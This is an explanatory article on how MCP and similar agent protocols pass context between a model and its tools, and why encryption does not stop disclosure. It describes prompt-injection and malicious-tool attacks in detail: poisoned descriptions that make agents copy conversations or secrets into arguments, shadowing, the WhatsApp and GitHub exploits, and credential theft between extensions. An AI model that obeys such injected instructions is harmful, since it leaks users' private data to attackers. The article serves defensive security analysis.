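# Context encryption and isolation in agent tool protocols

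## How an agent passes data between a model and its tools

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools to carry out a task. It searches a mailbox, reads a file or queries a database, and chooses its next step based on the result. The model's context is everything it reads when it produces a step. Context encryption makes this data unreadable to anyone without a key, and context isolation keeps one tool's data out of reach of other tools. The protocols that connect agents to tools encrypt the connections between machines, but they neither encrypt the context nor divide it between tools. Critics conclude that any connected tool can obtain whatever secrets the context holds. Judging that claim requires knowing which program holds which data at each point of a tool call.

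The most widely used of these protocols is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces it to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra proposed the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers at Anthropic. Anthropic published the protocol on November 25, 2024, so that developers would no longer have to write a separate connector for every data source (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). With a shared protocol, one connector to a mail service can work with many AI applications. In December 2025, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation.

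Use of MCP has grown quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that developers downloaded its software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, compared with about 90 million in November 2025. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is a better measure of activity than of the number of users. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls reached 98 times their January level by August. On December 5, 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 servers, the programs that offer tools through the protocol. Ten of them accounted for about 64 million of the 99 million installs the site could measure over 30 days. A user can therefore easily connect a well-known company's server alongside one from an author they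 have never heard of.

The current revision of the specification, dated 2026-07-28, made the protocol stateless. Each request carries all the information a server needs to process it, and a server can no longer rely on a continuing session. A server that has to keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns a handle, which is an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets March 30, 2027 as the target date for the next revision.

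### Host, client and server

The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It holds the conversation, calls the model and manages the connections to tools. For each connection, the host creates a client, which exchanges messages with only one server. The server offers one or more tools, which are functions the host can call at the model's request.

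A server can run on the user's computer or remotely, and the project's overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives an example of each. Claude Desktop can start a filesystem server on the user's computer and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, the channels that an operating system gives every program. The server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, runs on Sentry's platform, and the host reaches it over the internet by HTTP.

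The model receives text from the host and returns text to it, but takes no part in the protocol. Some hosts run a model on the user's machine, but many send the context to a model provider, which then also holds the data.

MCP also does not specify how the host arranges the collected text for the model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture*, the host combines the context from all its clients, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy, and the full conversation stays with the host.

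### An assistant with three servers

Suppose a user's assistant is connected to three servers. One gives access to the user's mail and another to a code repository. The third converts currencies and was written by a developer the user does not know. The user asks for the total in euros of the invoices in their mail.

The mail contains three invoices totaling 2,500 US dollars. The same messages contain a client's name and an API key, a secret string that a program uses to identify itself to an online service. Anyone who obtains the key can use the service in its owner's name. The converter needs only an amount and two currency codes, and the task does not involve the repository server.

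Requests that draw on several services are common. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a user asks ChatGPT to prepare them for a meeting, which may require calls to a calendar, Slack, a mailbox and Google Drive.

### A tool call, step by step

Before the model can use a tool, its context must include a description of that tool. The host's clients send each server a `tools/list` request. For every tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments. The converter's schema would list a number and two short strings. The host merges the lists from all its servers and places them in the context with its own instructions and the user's request.

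Each server's developer writes its descriptions, so the model now reads text from three outside parties. This text can be long. Model Context Protocol guidance for developers gives a figure of about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) for a host that loads every definition at the start, and about 2,000 for one that loads only what the task requires. Servers can also supply skills, which are longer instructions for multi-step work. Claude began to support skills in a public beta, described in Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), and it loads a skill only when a task calls for it.

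At this point the host and the model have the user's request and the tool descriptions. The mail server still has the mail, and the repository server still has the code. The converter has received only a request for its tool list, and that request normally includes the host application's name and version but nothing about the user or the task.

The model then writes a call with a tool's name and a set of arguments. To find the invoices, it first calls the mail server's search tool with the search word "invoice". The model cannot contact a server, so the call is only output until the host acts on it, and the host can show it to the user or refuse it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person be able to deny any call and that the host show the arguments before sending them. The specification uses "should" for these recommendations and "must" for requirements, so a host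 can leave them out. Until the host sends the call, the search word exists only in the host and at the model.

Once the host sends the search request, the mail server runs the search and returns the matching messages. The host appends them to the context, which now contains the amounts, the client's name and the API key. In this exchange, the mail server has received one search word, and the converter and the repository server have received nothing.

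Next the host calls the model again, this time with the longer context. The model adds up the three amounts and writes a call to the converter. The host puts the call into a JSON-RPC message, a standard text format in which one program asks another to run a named function:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "convert_currency",
    "arguments": { "amount": 2500, "from": "USD", "to": "EUR" }
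  }
}
```

A real message also carries metadata: the protocol version, the client's capabilities and, normally, the application's name. If the converter is remote, transport encryption protects the message only until it arrives. The converter then holds the amount, the two currency codes and the metadata. It does not hold the client's name or the API key, because the model did not copy them into the arguments, although both were in the context when it wrote the call.

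The converter runs its function and returns a result, which at a rate of 0.90 would be 2,250 euros. The host appends this result to the context and calls the model again, and the model writes the answer for the user. The context now holds all the data exchanged during the task, while the converter has only what the host sent it. The converter's operator may keep a record of what it received for as long as they like.

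Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, set out the same loop as an algorithm. They derived it from OpenClaw and similar agents, open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine with access to files, mail and online accounts. In slightly simplified notation, the host begins with a message list

M₁ = [system prompt, user's request],

where the system prompt contains the host's instructions, the tool descriptions and any stored notes. At each step *i* the model produces an output from the whole list:

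xᵢ = LLM(Mᵢ).

If xᵢ is a tool call, the host runs it, obtains a result rᵢ and extends the list:

Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ + [xᵢ, rᵢ].

The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. In the invoice task, r₁ is the mail and x₂ is the call to the converter. M₂ includes r₁, so the model can read the mail, including the key, when it writes the converter's arguments. The converter receives only those arguments, not M₂. The model therefore has to write data from the mail into a call for it to reach the converter through this loop.

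### Four things called memory

In discussions of agent security, "memory" refers to several different data stores, and a tool with access to one may not have access to the others.

| Store | What it is | Where it is | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model reads for its next step | In the host, and with the model provider if the model is remote | The request, the tool descriptions, the messages found, the converted amount |
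| Agent memory | Notes that outlast a task | In files or a database outside the model | A note that the user wants totals in euros |
| Process memory | The working data of a running program | In the computer's main memory, in a separate area for each process | The host's copy of the conversation; the converter's copy of the amount |
| Stored credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens with which programs log in | In files, environment variables or the operating system's key store | The token with which the mail server opens the mailbox |

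Data can move between stores, as when the host loads agent memory into the context for a new task. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined keep their memory in text files, with lasting lessons separate from daily notes. When the context nears its maximum length, these agents condense it, and errors or text planted by an attacker can end up in the stored notes and influence later tasks.

An operating system gives each running program its own area of memory and ordinarily stops other programs from reading it, a protection that the context lacks. A converter running as a separate process on the user's computer does not gain access to the host's conversation merely because both programs are on the same machine.

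Credentials need not enter the context. The mail server can use its token to log in to the mailbox and pass only the messages to the host, so the model never receives the token. The API key in the invoice mail is also a credential, but it entered the context with the rest of the message because somebody had typed it there.

### One sequence without access rights

A language model reads its context as a single sequence of tokens. Markers in the sequence show where the user's words end and a tool result begins, and developers train models to give the user's instructions more weight than text from a tool. Both measures affect what a model is likely to do, but neither enforces access rights. A host can label a passage "for the mail server only", but the label is just more text, and nothing inside the model checks it before the passage influences a call to a different server.

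Pirch and colleagues studied four agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. They found no deliberate attempt in any of them to keep one tool's results from the next tool. This includes IronClaw, which makes security a main design goal, and NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent inside a restricted environment. The study contrasts the shared context with process memory, where the processor checks a program's permission before letting it read an address.

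The lack of access rights also makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in data or in a tool description that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. In the invoice example, anyone can email the user, so a stranger's message may enter the context along with the invoices. The converter's author can also write a tool description that asks for more than an amount and two currency codes. Either way, the attacker wants to change the arguments the model writes in its next call, because the host will send them to a server. Models often ignore such text, and a host can add instructions telling them to do so, but these instructions enter the same sequence as the attack, and later text can override them. Pirch and colleagues doubt that models will become resistant to such manipulation in the foreseeable future, so they treat the model as untrusted and want the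 software around it to enforce limits on what it can do.

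## What a connected tool can and cannot see

The claim that any connected tool can obtain the secrets in an agent's memory rests on two premises:

1. An agent's context often contains secrets while the agent works.
2. Any server connected to the host can obtain what the context contains.

The invoice task supports premise 1, since a single mail search put an API key into the context. Premise 2 could mean that a server reads the context directly, as a program reads a file, but the protocol gives servers no such access. It could also mean that a server's author gets the model to copy the context into a tool call. Researchers have shown this repeatedly since 2025, with success rates from about 20% to nearly 100%.

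### The isolation principle

Under a design principle in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture document, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. Each server should receive only the context it needs, and the host should control any exchange between servers.

The protocol's messages mostly follow this principle. Apart from one option the project has since deprecated, a server cannot request the conversation or another server's results. But the messages do not limit what the model may write into an argument. If a tool's schema includes a text field, a call with the user's entire mailbox in that field is as valid as a call with one word.

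The specification's overview adds that hosts must obtain the user's consent before they expose user data to a server or invoke a tool, and that they should distrust descriptions of a tool's behavior unless the server is trusted. According to the overview, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and developers should build consent screens and access controls into their applications. These rules are also weaker than formal requirements, because the overview gives "must" and "should" their formal meaning only in capital letters and the rules use lower case.

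The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has some normative security requirements, although Mohiuddin writes that it has none in an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the internet's main standards body. According to the specification's list of changes, the July 2026 revision requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response and forbids them to reuse credentials with a different authorization server. These requirements protect the login to a server but do not affect what the model sends once the server is connected.

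### Routes by which data reaches a server

Most data reaches a server in the arguments of a tool call. This is model-mediated disclosure, because the model writes the arguments, but the server's author can influence what it writes through the tool's description and schema. The software developer Simon Willison discusses a tool that adds two numbers and has an extra text argument. Its description instructs the model to read a private file and put the contents in that argument. The tool returns the correct sum and sends the text to an outside address. The server gets the contents from the model and never opens the file itself.

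A server on the user's own computer can also read data directly. It normally runs as an ordinary program under the user's account, so unless something restricts it, it can open any file the user can open. It can also read the environment variables that the host passes to it at startup. These reads do not involve the model, so a confirmation window for tool calls does not reveal them. The server can read agent memory and lists of installed tools if the host keeps them in files, and service keys if they are in plaintext configuration files. It can find the current conversation on disk only if the host saves a transcript. A remote server cannot read the user's files.

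The deprecated option belonged to sampling, a feature that lets a server send a prompt to the host, which runs its model on the prompt and returns the generated text. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* defines a field named `includeContext`, which the server uses to request context from itself (`"thisServer"`) or from every connected server (`"allServers"`). The default is `"none"`.

With `"allServers"`, MCP came closest to giving one server a way to request another's data. Model Context Protocol's *Enum ContextInclusion*, a reference page for programmers, describes the context as attached to the prompt. If the host followed this description, the other servers' data went to the model, and the requesting server received only what the model wrote. But that server had written the prompt, so it could ask for a summary or a copy of the data. The specification is less clear, and in one place it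 describes the context as something the client includes "in its response". A host that took this literally could have sent the data to the server without passing it through the model.

The specification allows a host to ignore the field without telling the server, for example to protect sensitive information. It also recommends that a person be able to refuse any sampling request. The project began to discourage the two values in its November 2025 revision and deprecated all of sampling in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), sampling cannot be removed before the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027. Until then it stays in the specification, and older hosts may continue to support it.

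| Route | What the attacker can obtain | Type | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments of a tool call | Whatever the model writes | Model-mediated | The model selects the tool and fills in the arguments |
| Files and environment variables | Whatever the user's account can read | Direct read | The server runs on the user's computer without restrictions |
| Sampling with `includeContext` | Text the model generates from added context | Model-mediated, if the host adds the context to the prompt | The host supports the deprecated option and honors the request |
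| A call to a different server | Data sent to an address the attacker controls | Model-mediated | Another connected tool can send or publish data |

### Getting the model to hand over its context

The security company Trail of Bits describes an early attack of this kind in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025). The attacker puts an instruction in a tool's description for the model to forward the conversation once the user types a chosen everyday phrase. The trigger can also be sensitive data, such as an API key, so that the tool behaves normally until such data appears. The instruction has to be explicit, so a user or a scanner could notice it.

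Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, showed that such an instruction is unnecessary. They list three conditions for theft of the context through a malicious tool:

1. The agent selects the tool.
2. The agent passes its context to the tool as arguments.
3. The tool's code sends those arguments to the attacker.

A remote server meets condition 3 as soon as the call arrives, because its operator then has the data. Condition 2 had received little attention, although malicious code cannot make up for its absence.

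To meet conditions 1 and 2 together, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write tool names and descriptions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from their scores. The training data was 800 simulated users, each with a request, three rounds of earlier conversation and three to five harmless tools. In each trial, an agent received one user's context with the new tool added. The description scored 0 if the agent did not select the tool. Otherwise it scored 1 plus a bonus of up to 1, depending on how closely the arguments matched the target part of the context. The resulting descriptions present the tool as a normal part of the work and the user's data as something it needs to function correctly.

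Jia and colleagues then tested the descriptions on 200 new simulated users. They measured how much of the context leaked by comparing the arguments *A* with the true context *C*:

similarity = 1 − Lev(*A*, *C*) / max(|*A*|, |*C*|).

Lev(*A*, *C*) is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and |*A*| and |*C*| are the lengths of the two texts. An exact copy has a similarity of 1. The averages in the table include only cases where the agent selected the malicious tool.

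| Model running the agent | Tool selected, attack on the request | Similarity | Tool selected, attack on the conversation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 82% | 1.00 | 77% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 71% | 0.99 | 70% | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 0.94 | 66% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 0.98 | 65% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 0.91 | 65% | 0.94 |
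| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 0.95 | 67% | 0.91 |

Once an agent had selected the tool, it usually copied the user's request almost word for word. The attack also extracted the names of installed tools. With GPT-5.1, the agent selected the malicious tool in 85% of cases and then disclosed an average of 84% of the names.

A tool that an agent selects does not necessarily receive much of the user's request. Jia and colleagues adapted two earlier attacks, AMA and ToolTweak, which aim to make the model more likely to select a tool. When agents selected those tools, the similarity between the arguments and the user's request was only 0.20 and 0.17, respectively. A third attack, ToolHijacker, reached 0.74, so a tool can sometimes obtain most of a request even when its description is not optimized to extract it.

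The researchers also tried their attack over MCP on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code chose among 20 tools and selected the malicious one in 22 of 100 trials. The similarity averaged 0.77 in those 22 trials. The researchers had trained their descriptions only against an open model, Qwen-3.5-9B.

Jia and colleagues' figures give only weak support to their suggestion that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions better. In the attack on the request, the agent with GPT-5.1 selected the malicious tool less often than the agent with the small Qwen-3.5-9B, and Claude Code selected it least often. However, Claude Code also had more tools to choose from, which made the attack less effective in the other tests too. Newer models have come out since GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these rates describe models from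 2025 and early 2026 and may not hold for current ones.

The defenses Jia and colleagues tested gave little protection. Three of them, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, train a model to ignore injected instructions. The tests used versions built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. In the attack on the conversation, StruQ and SecAlign each cut the selection rate from 67% to 6%, while Meta-SecAlign left it at 68%. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to a general loss of skill at using tools. But the unprotected model chose the right tool in only 18% of harmless tasks, and that rate fell only slightly, to 15% with StruQ and 17% with SecAlign. Argument quality fell more clearly, from 3.55 on a ten-point scale to 2.83 with StruQ and 2.57 with SecAlign. Results from a model that uses tools this badly are a poor guide to how the same training would affect a capable agent.

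Scanners for malicious tools did worse. The researchers tested four on 200 malicious and 200 harmless descriptions. The scanners flagged at most 2% of the harmless descriptions but missed 97% to 100% of the malicious ones. One of them, MCPScan, caught none even though it was designed for MCP. These scanners look for suspicious instructions, but the ContextLeak descriptions read like ordinary documentation.

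A host could instead inspect the arguments before it sends them. Jia and colleagues proposed this but did not test it, and they note that legitimate tools often need data from the context too.

The attack obtained requests, conversations and tool lists, but the researchers did not test it on a message that a mail server had just returned, which is one kind of data that matters in the invoice task. In most trials, the agent called only the malicious tool, so the context contained no results from other tools.

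### Tools that pose as helpers

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) studies the theft of data that other tools handle. It covers LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents, in which a tool is not allowed to read other tools' results directly. A malicious tool can still obtain them if it appears to help with the same task. For example, its author can present it as a way to check another tool's input or explain that tool's errors, and the model then calls it just before or after that tool.

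In one example, a user wants to find the nearest airport. A malicious tool offers to validate the location, and the description of its argument includes a request for the user's current address. If the address is in the context, the model supplies it. The address seems relevant to an airport search, so neither the user nor the model has an obvious reason to object.

Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to find out how many real tools this affects. For each of 66 tools from the two frameworks, Chord generated a malicious helper and ran the agent on suitable tasks. The model called the helper at least once for 50 of the 66 tools, and for 48 of them the helper also obtained data that the real tool had handled. The 66 tools were the targets of the attack, so the result does not mean that their developers steal data.

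The figure of 48 out of 66, or 73%, is the share of tools against which at least one attempt succeeded, not the chance that any given attempt at theft succeeds. Chord made ten attempts on each tool, five with the helper before the real tool and five with the helper after it. For LangChain tools, the median success rate for harvesting was 100% when the helper ran first and 30% when it ran second. For Llama-Index tools, the medians were 80% and 60%. The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and their rates are now mainly of historical interest.

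Four defenses made no consistent difference in a smaller test with ten of the tools. Without a defense, helpers that ran first obtained data in 49% of attempts and helpers that ran second in 46%. The rates were 55% and 44% with a defense modeled on AirGapAgent, which removes unnecessary data from arguments before they leave the agent, and 51% and 61% with a filter that removes unneeded tools. Li and colleagues attribute such variation to randomness in the model's output. They explain that removing unnecessary data failed because the helpers requested only data that fitted the task, so the defense treated it as necessary.

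A wider catalog comes from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*. It covers 31 types of attack on MCP agents, and the researchers ran most of them ten times each. Several depend on the shared context:

| Attack | How it works | Success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| File retrieval | A description makes the agent read a sensitive file and send out its contents | 100% |
| Tool replacement | A description presents a rival tool as outdated, so the model uses the malicious one | 100% |
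| Shadowing | One tool's description changes how the model uses another tool | 80% |
| Cooperation between tools | One tool brings data into the context, and another receives it | 30% |

Shadowing works even if the model never calls the malicious tool, because the host has already placed its description in the context. The attack with two cooperating tools shows that data can move without being requested. The first tool added numbers and had an argument called `sidenote`, which the model filled with the contents of a private file. The second tool divided numbers and had an unexplained argument of the same name. The model inferred what belonged there and supplied the file's contents again. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the model passed the data to the second tool, although they write that the tool "directly accesses" it.

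Guo and colleagues blame this on a lack of isolation in MCP's shared context, but the protocol does not require a shared context and leaves that choice to the host. Their success rates are also rough, since eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. They do not name the model they tested. The agent asked the user before deleting a file or running code, but not before reading or copying files.

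### Two demonstrations and a theft

On April 7, 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, which describes an attack on an assistant that could read and send WhatsApp messages. The assistant was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that the researchers controlled. The second server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it. When the server restarted, it supplied a new description that changed how the model sent WhatsApp messages.

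The next time the user asked the assistant to send a message, the model addressed it to the researchers' number and attached the chat history from the context. The attack did not require a call to the malicious tool, and the tool's server received no data. Running that server in a restricted environment would not have stopped this, because the history left through WhatsApp's own sending function. WhatsApp's encryption did not stop it because the trusted server had already given the assistant readable messages.

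The user had to confirm the message before the assistant sent it, but the confirmation window showed only an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting unless the user scrolled far to the right to see the rest of the text. Two days later, the researchers added an experiment without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing injected instructions, and when the assistant listed the user's chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. They found this version somewhat harder to carry out and suspect that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions.

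Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) describes a second case, involving GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to code repositories. An attacker posts an issue, a public comment about a software project, in a user's public repository and includes instructions for the user's agent. When the agent reads the issue, the instructions get it to retrieve data from the user's private repositories and disclose it. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the attack did not exploit a bug in the server. The server worked with the user's account, so it was allowed to read the private repositories as well as the public one.

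*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together make a theft like the GitHub attack possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. GitHub's server met all three by itself. The attack involved no malicious tool, and no server accessed another's data, so keeping servers apart would not have prevented the leak.

Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, and Invariant Labs did not report that criminals had used either attack. A real theft became public later in 2025. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* reports that Koi Security, a security company, discovered a malicious package called postmark-mcp. From version 1.0.16, the package secretly forwarded its users' emails to the attackers. Users had connected it to handle email, so their agents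 gave it the emails as part of its normal work, and it did not have to manipulate the model or reach into the context.

### What the currency converter could obtain

A connected tool has no general right to read the context. In the invoice task, an honest converter never receives the API key, so the critics are wrong if they mean that every tool can see the secrets in the context. Their claim is much closer to the truth for a malicious tool, which can often get the model to send it those secrets.

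Suppose the converter's author adds an argument for the text in which the amount appeared and describes it as needed to confirm the currency. The model calls the converter after the mail search, when the context already contains the invoices. It could copy an entire message into the argument, including the client's name and the API key. Asking for this text would look reasonable, as in the airport example. A user who saw the full arguments might notice the message, but a host that displays only the first line would hide it. A tool that the agent calls before the mail search, as in most ContextLeak trials, would get the user's request and perhaps the list of tools, but not the key, which has not yet entered the context.

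What the converter can see also depends on where it runs. A remote service has no access to the user's files, but an unrestricted program on the user's computer could search them for saved notes and credentials. If it found the token the mail server uses to log in, the converter's author could open the mailbox and read the API key there without involving the model.

The author could steal the key even if the model never calls the converter. If the mail server can send messages as well as read them, a description like the one in the WhatsApp attack could lead the model to email the invoices to the author's address. The converter's records would then show only that the host had requested its list of tools.

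## What encryption can and cannot hide in an agent system

Encryption turns readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext that nobody can read without a key. It can help protect a stored token that gives access to the user's mailbox. It does much less to stop the model from sending an API key to a converter tool, because the model works on plaintext and the converter is the intended recipient of the call.

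### Four kinds of encryption

Different kinds of encryption keep different people from reading data. Encryption in transit protects data on the connection between two machines, and encryption at rest protects stored data. Payload encryption keeps the content of a message encrypted all the way from its sender to its intended recipient, so a gateway that passes the message along cannot read it. Encryption in use protects data while a computer processes it.

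| Kind | Who cannot read the data | Who still can | What MCP provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | Someone listening on the network | The machines at both ends of the connection | HTTPS is mandatory for login endpoints; the transport's security list does not mention TLS |
| At rest | Someone who copies a file without the key | Any program that can obtain the key or get another program to decrypt the file | Secure storage of login tokens is mandatory; the method is open |
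| Payload | Gateways and other intermediaries | The sender and the recipient | No format for tool arguments or results; optional for `requestState`, a field described below |
| In use | The operator of the machine that processes the data | Code inside protected hardware, or whoever holds the key | Nothing |

A local server and the host exchange messages on the same computer, so there is no network connection to encrypt. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) places the local server inside the host's trust boundary, whereas a remote server needs the same transport security as any other web application.

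*Streamable HTTP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists three protections for remote connections. A server must check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website behind a request. It should also authenticate all connections and, if it runs locally, accept them only from the same computer. TLS is not on the list, although the sample address begins with `https`. *Authorization Security Considerations* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires HTTPS for the endpoints of authorization servers, which handle logins. It also requires developers to follow the communication-security rules of OAuth 2.1, the login standard that the protocol uses. But as WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, points out, authorization is still optional in the July 2026 revision. The HTTPS rules for logins therefore do not clearly cover a server without a login.

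MCP does not itself encrypt message content, but TLS can protect an ordinary remote connection without any work on the messages. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore overstates the problem when it argues that developers are forced to write their own cryptography. It also argues that they often get it wrong. The study's scanner found cryptographic code in 720 of 9,403 MCP servers and errors in 19.7% of those, or about 140 servers. Some developers had written API keys into their programs. One tool offered DES, an obsolete cipher, in a mode that encrypts identical blocks identically and so reveals patterns. Another server's login tokens depended on MD5, a hash function that attackers can defeat.

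### Authenticated encryption

Some of these errors come from building encryption out of parts that do not protect each other. Authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD) is a standard construction that both hides a message and reveals any change to it. The sender computes

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, P, A),

where K is the secret key, N is a number that the sender never repeats with the same key, P is the plaintext and A is the associated data. The results are the ciphertext C and a tag T, a short check value. The recipient computes

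Decrypt(K, N, C, T, A),

which returns P if everything matches and an error if anything has changed. The associated data stays readable, but the tag depends on it. AES-GCM is a widely used cipher of this kind.

Associated data can bind a message to the circumstances in which it is valid. Suppose a mail service gives a user called Ana a sealed token and uses this associated data:

A = (server: mail, user: Ana, expires: 15:00).

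When somebody presents the token, the service rebuilds A from its own name, the logged-in user's name and the expiry time sent with the token. If a user called Ben presents Ana's token, the rebuilt A contains Ben's name and decryption fails. Decryption also fails if Ben changes the expiry time to 16:00 or takes the token to a calendar service that shares the key. The service still has to compare the expiry time with a clock, because the tag shows only that nobody has altered that time.

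A developer can instead put the server, user and expiry time inside the plaintext and check them after decryption. This binds the token to those values just as firmly and also hides them. Neither method stops Ana from presenting a valid token twice before it expires. To prevent that, the service has to record the tokens it has already accepted.

AEAD controls who can open a ciphertext and where it works. It has no effect on what a recipient does with the plaintext afterward.

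### Why the model can still pass on what it reads

The main argument against relying on encryption has three steps:

1. A model has to read data in plaintext to reason about it.
2. A model can copy whatever it reads into the arguments of a tool call.
3. The host sends those arguments to a server, which can read them because it is the intended recipient.

Encryption alone therefore does not stop disclosure through the model. The invoice task is a good test because we can add every practical layer of encryption to the task and trace the API key through it.

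Suppose the mail service keeps its messages on an encrypted disk. It decrypts the three invoices to answer the search and sends them to the host over TLS. The host keeps its conversations in an encrypted file, but it has to assemble the model's context in plaintext, and it sends that context to the model provider over TLS. The model reads the invoice amounts and the API key in the same messages.

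As before, the converter's description leads the model to copy a whole message into the argument. The host then encrypts the call so that only the converter can read it, not the gateways in between. When the converter decrypts the call, its author gets the API key in the message. No layer of encryption has failed, because none was designed to keep data from the converter.

The malicious tools in ContextLeak would likewise have received the same text over any encrypted connection.

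Step 1 does not apply to all the data in the context. The model needs the amounts to add them up, but does not need the API key. A host could leave the key encrypted or replace it with a placeholder, so that the model could pass on only a useless string. This works as long as the host does not restore the key for the wrong server. An early attempt to encrypt stored credentials failed for this reason.

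### Credentials on disk

In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* described API keys stored in plaintext across the MCP ecosystem. The company found plaintext keys in official servers for GitLab, Google Maps and Postgres, and in third-party tools. Many servers received their keys from a configuration file that the host managed. On macOS, every user and program could read Claude Desktop's file. Malware could find it because its location was known, and backup software could copy it to a cloud service.

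Conversation logs were a second source of keys. Some users typed credentials into the chat so that the model could pass them to a server, and hosts often saved the whole conversation. Trail of Bits found that the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf kept these logs in files that every user of the computer could read. In the invoice task, the mail search brings the API key into the conversation, so the key would end up in such a log without the user typing it.

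A community-built server for the design tool Figma saved the user's token in a file that others could change under some system settings. An attacker could replace the token with one for the attacker's own account, and the user would then save confidential designs in that account.

*Whispering Secrets Loudly* (2025), published the same month by the security company Cyata, showed that one malicious local server could collect all the other servers' keys from this file as soon as it started. Cyata reported the problem to Anthropic, which marked the report as a duplicate.

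Claude Desktop later gained encrypted storage for extensions, which are packages that install a local server. If a developer marked a setting as sensitive, the application encrypted its value with the operating system's credential manager. In *Whispering Secrets Loudly*, a sequel that Cyata published in July, Tene and Weizman (2025) showed how one extension could still obtain another's keys. The encrypted values were not tied to the extension that had stored them, so a malicious extension could copy them into its own settings, mark them as sensitive and wait for the application to restart. Claude Desktop then decrypted the values and passed them to the malicious extension. The method worked on Windows and macOS.

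The application was at fault, not the cipher, because it decrypted values for whichever extension presented them. Associated data is designed to prevent this. If the application had included the owning extension's identity as associated data when it encrypted a value, decryption for any other extension would have failed. This would not have been a complete defense, since an extension with the user's full privileges might also alter the files of the extension that owns the key.

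Encryption at rest did improve security, as Tene and Weizman acknowledge. Someone who finds an old backup of the settings file can no longer get usable keys from it. They tested Claude Desktop as it was in July 2025 and do not report a fix in their post.

The current Model Context Protocol specification requires clients and servers to store tokens securely. It also recommends short-lived access tokens and requires each server to reject tokens issued for a different server, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. These rules apply to tokens from the protocol's own login process. For local servers, the June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommended taking credentials from the environment instead. Claude Desktop also delivered the keys through environment variables in both of Cyata's tests.

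### Sealed state in the current revision

The July 2026 revision of MCP has one place where payload encryption fits directly into the protocol, the `requestState` field. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* defines this field for calls in which the server needs more information partway through, such as a user's confirmation. Since the protocol no longer has sessions, the server can put its unfinished work in the field and send it to the client, which returns it with the answer.

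Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, uses the example of a tool that deletes three files. The exchange has four steps:

1. The client calls the tool.
2. The server returns a question for the user together with `requestState`, which records the names of the files and the fact that the user has not yet confirmed. The server can now forget the request.
3. The host asks the user. The client then repeats the original call under a new request number and adds the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
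4. The server checks the state, restores its place in the task and deletes the files.

The server's operator can run many copies of the server, and any copy with the right key can carry out step 4.

A malicious client could change the state before returning it. In Körbächer's example, the client alters the record to show that the task has passed the confirmation step and replaces the three files with a system file. A server that trusted the record would delete the system file without anyone's consent. Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text, would not prevent this, because anyone can decode the data, edit it and encode it again.

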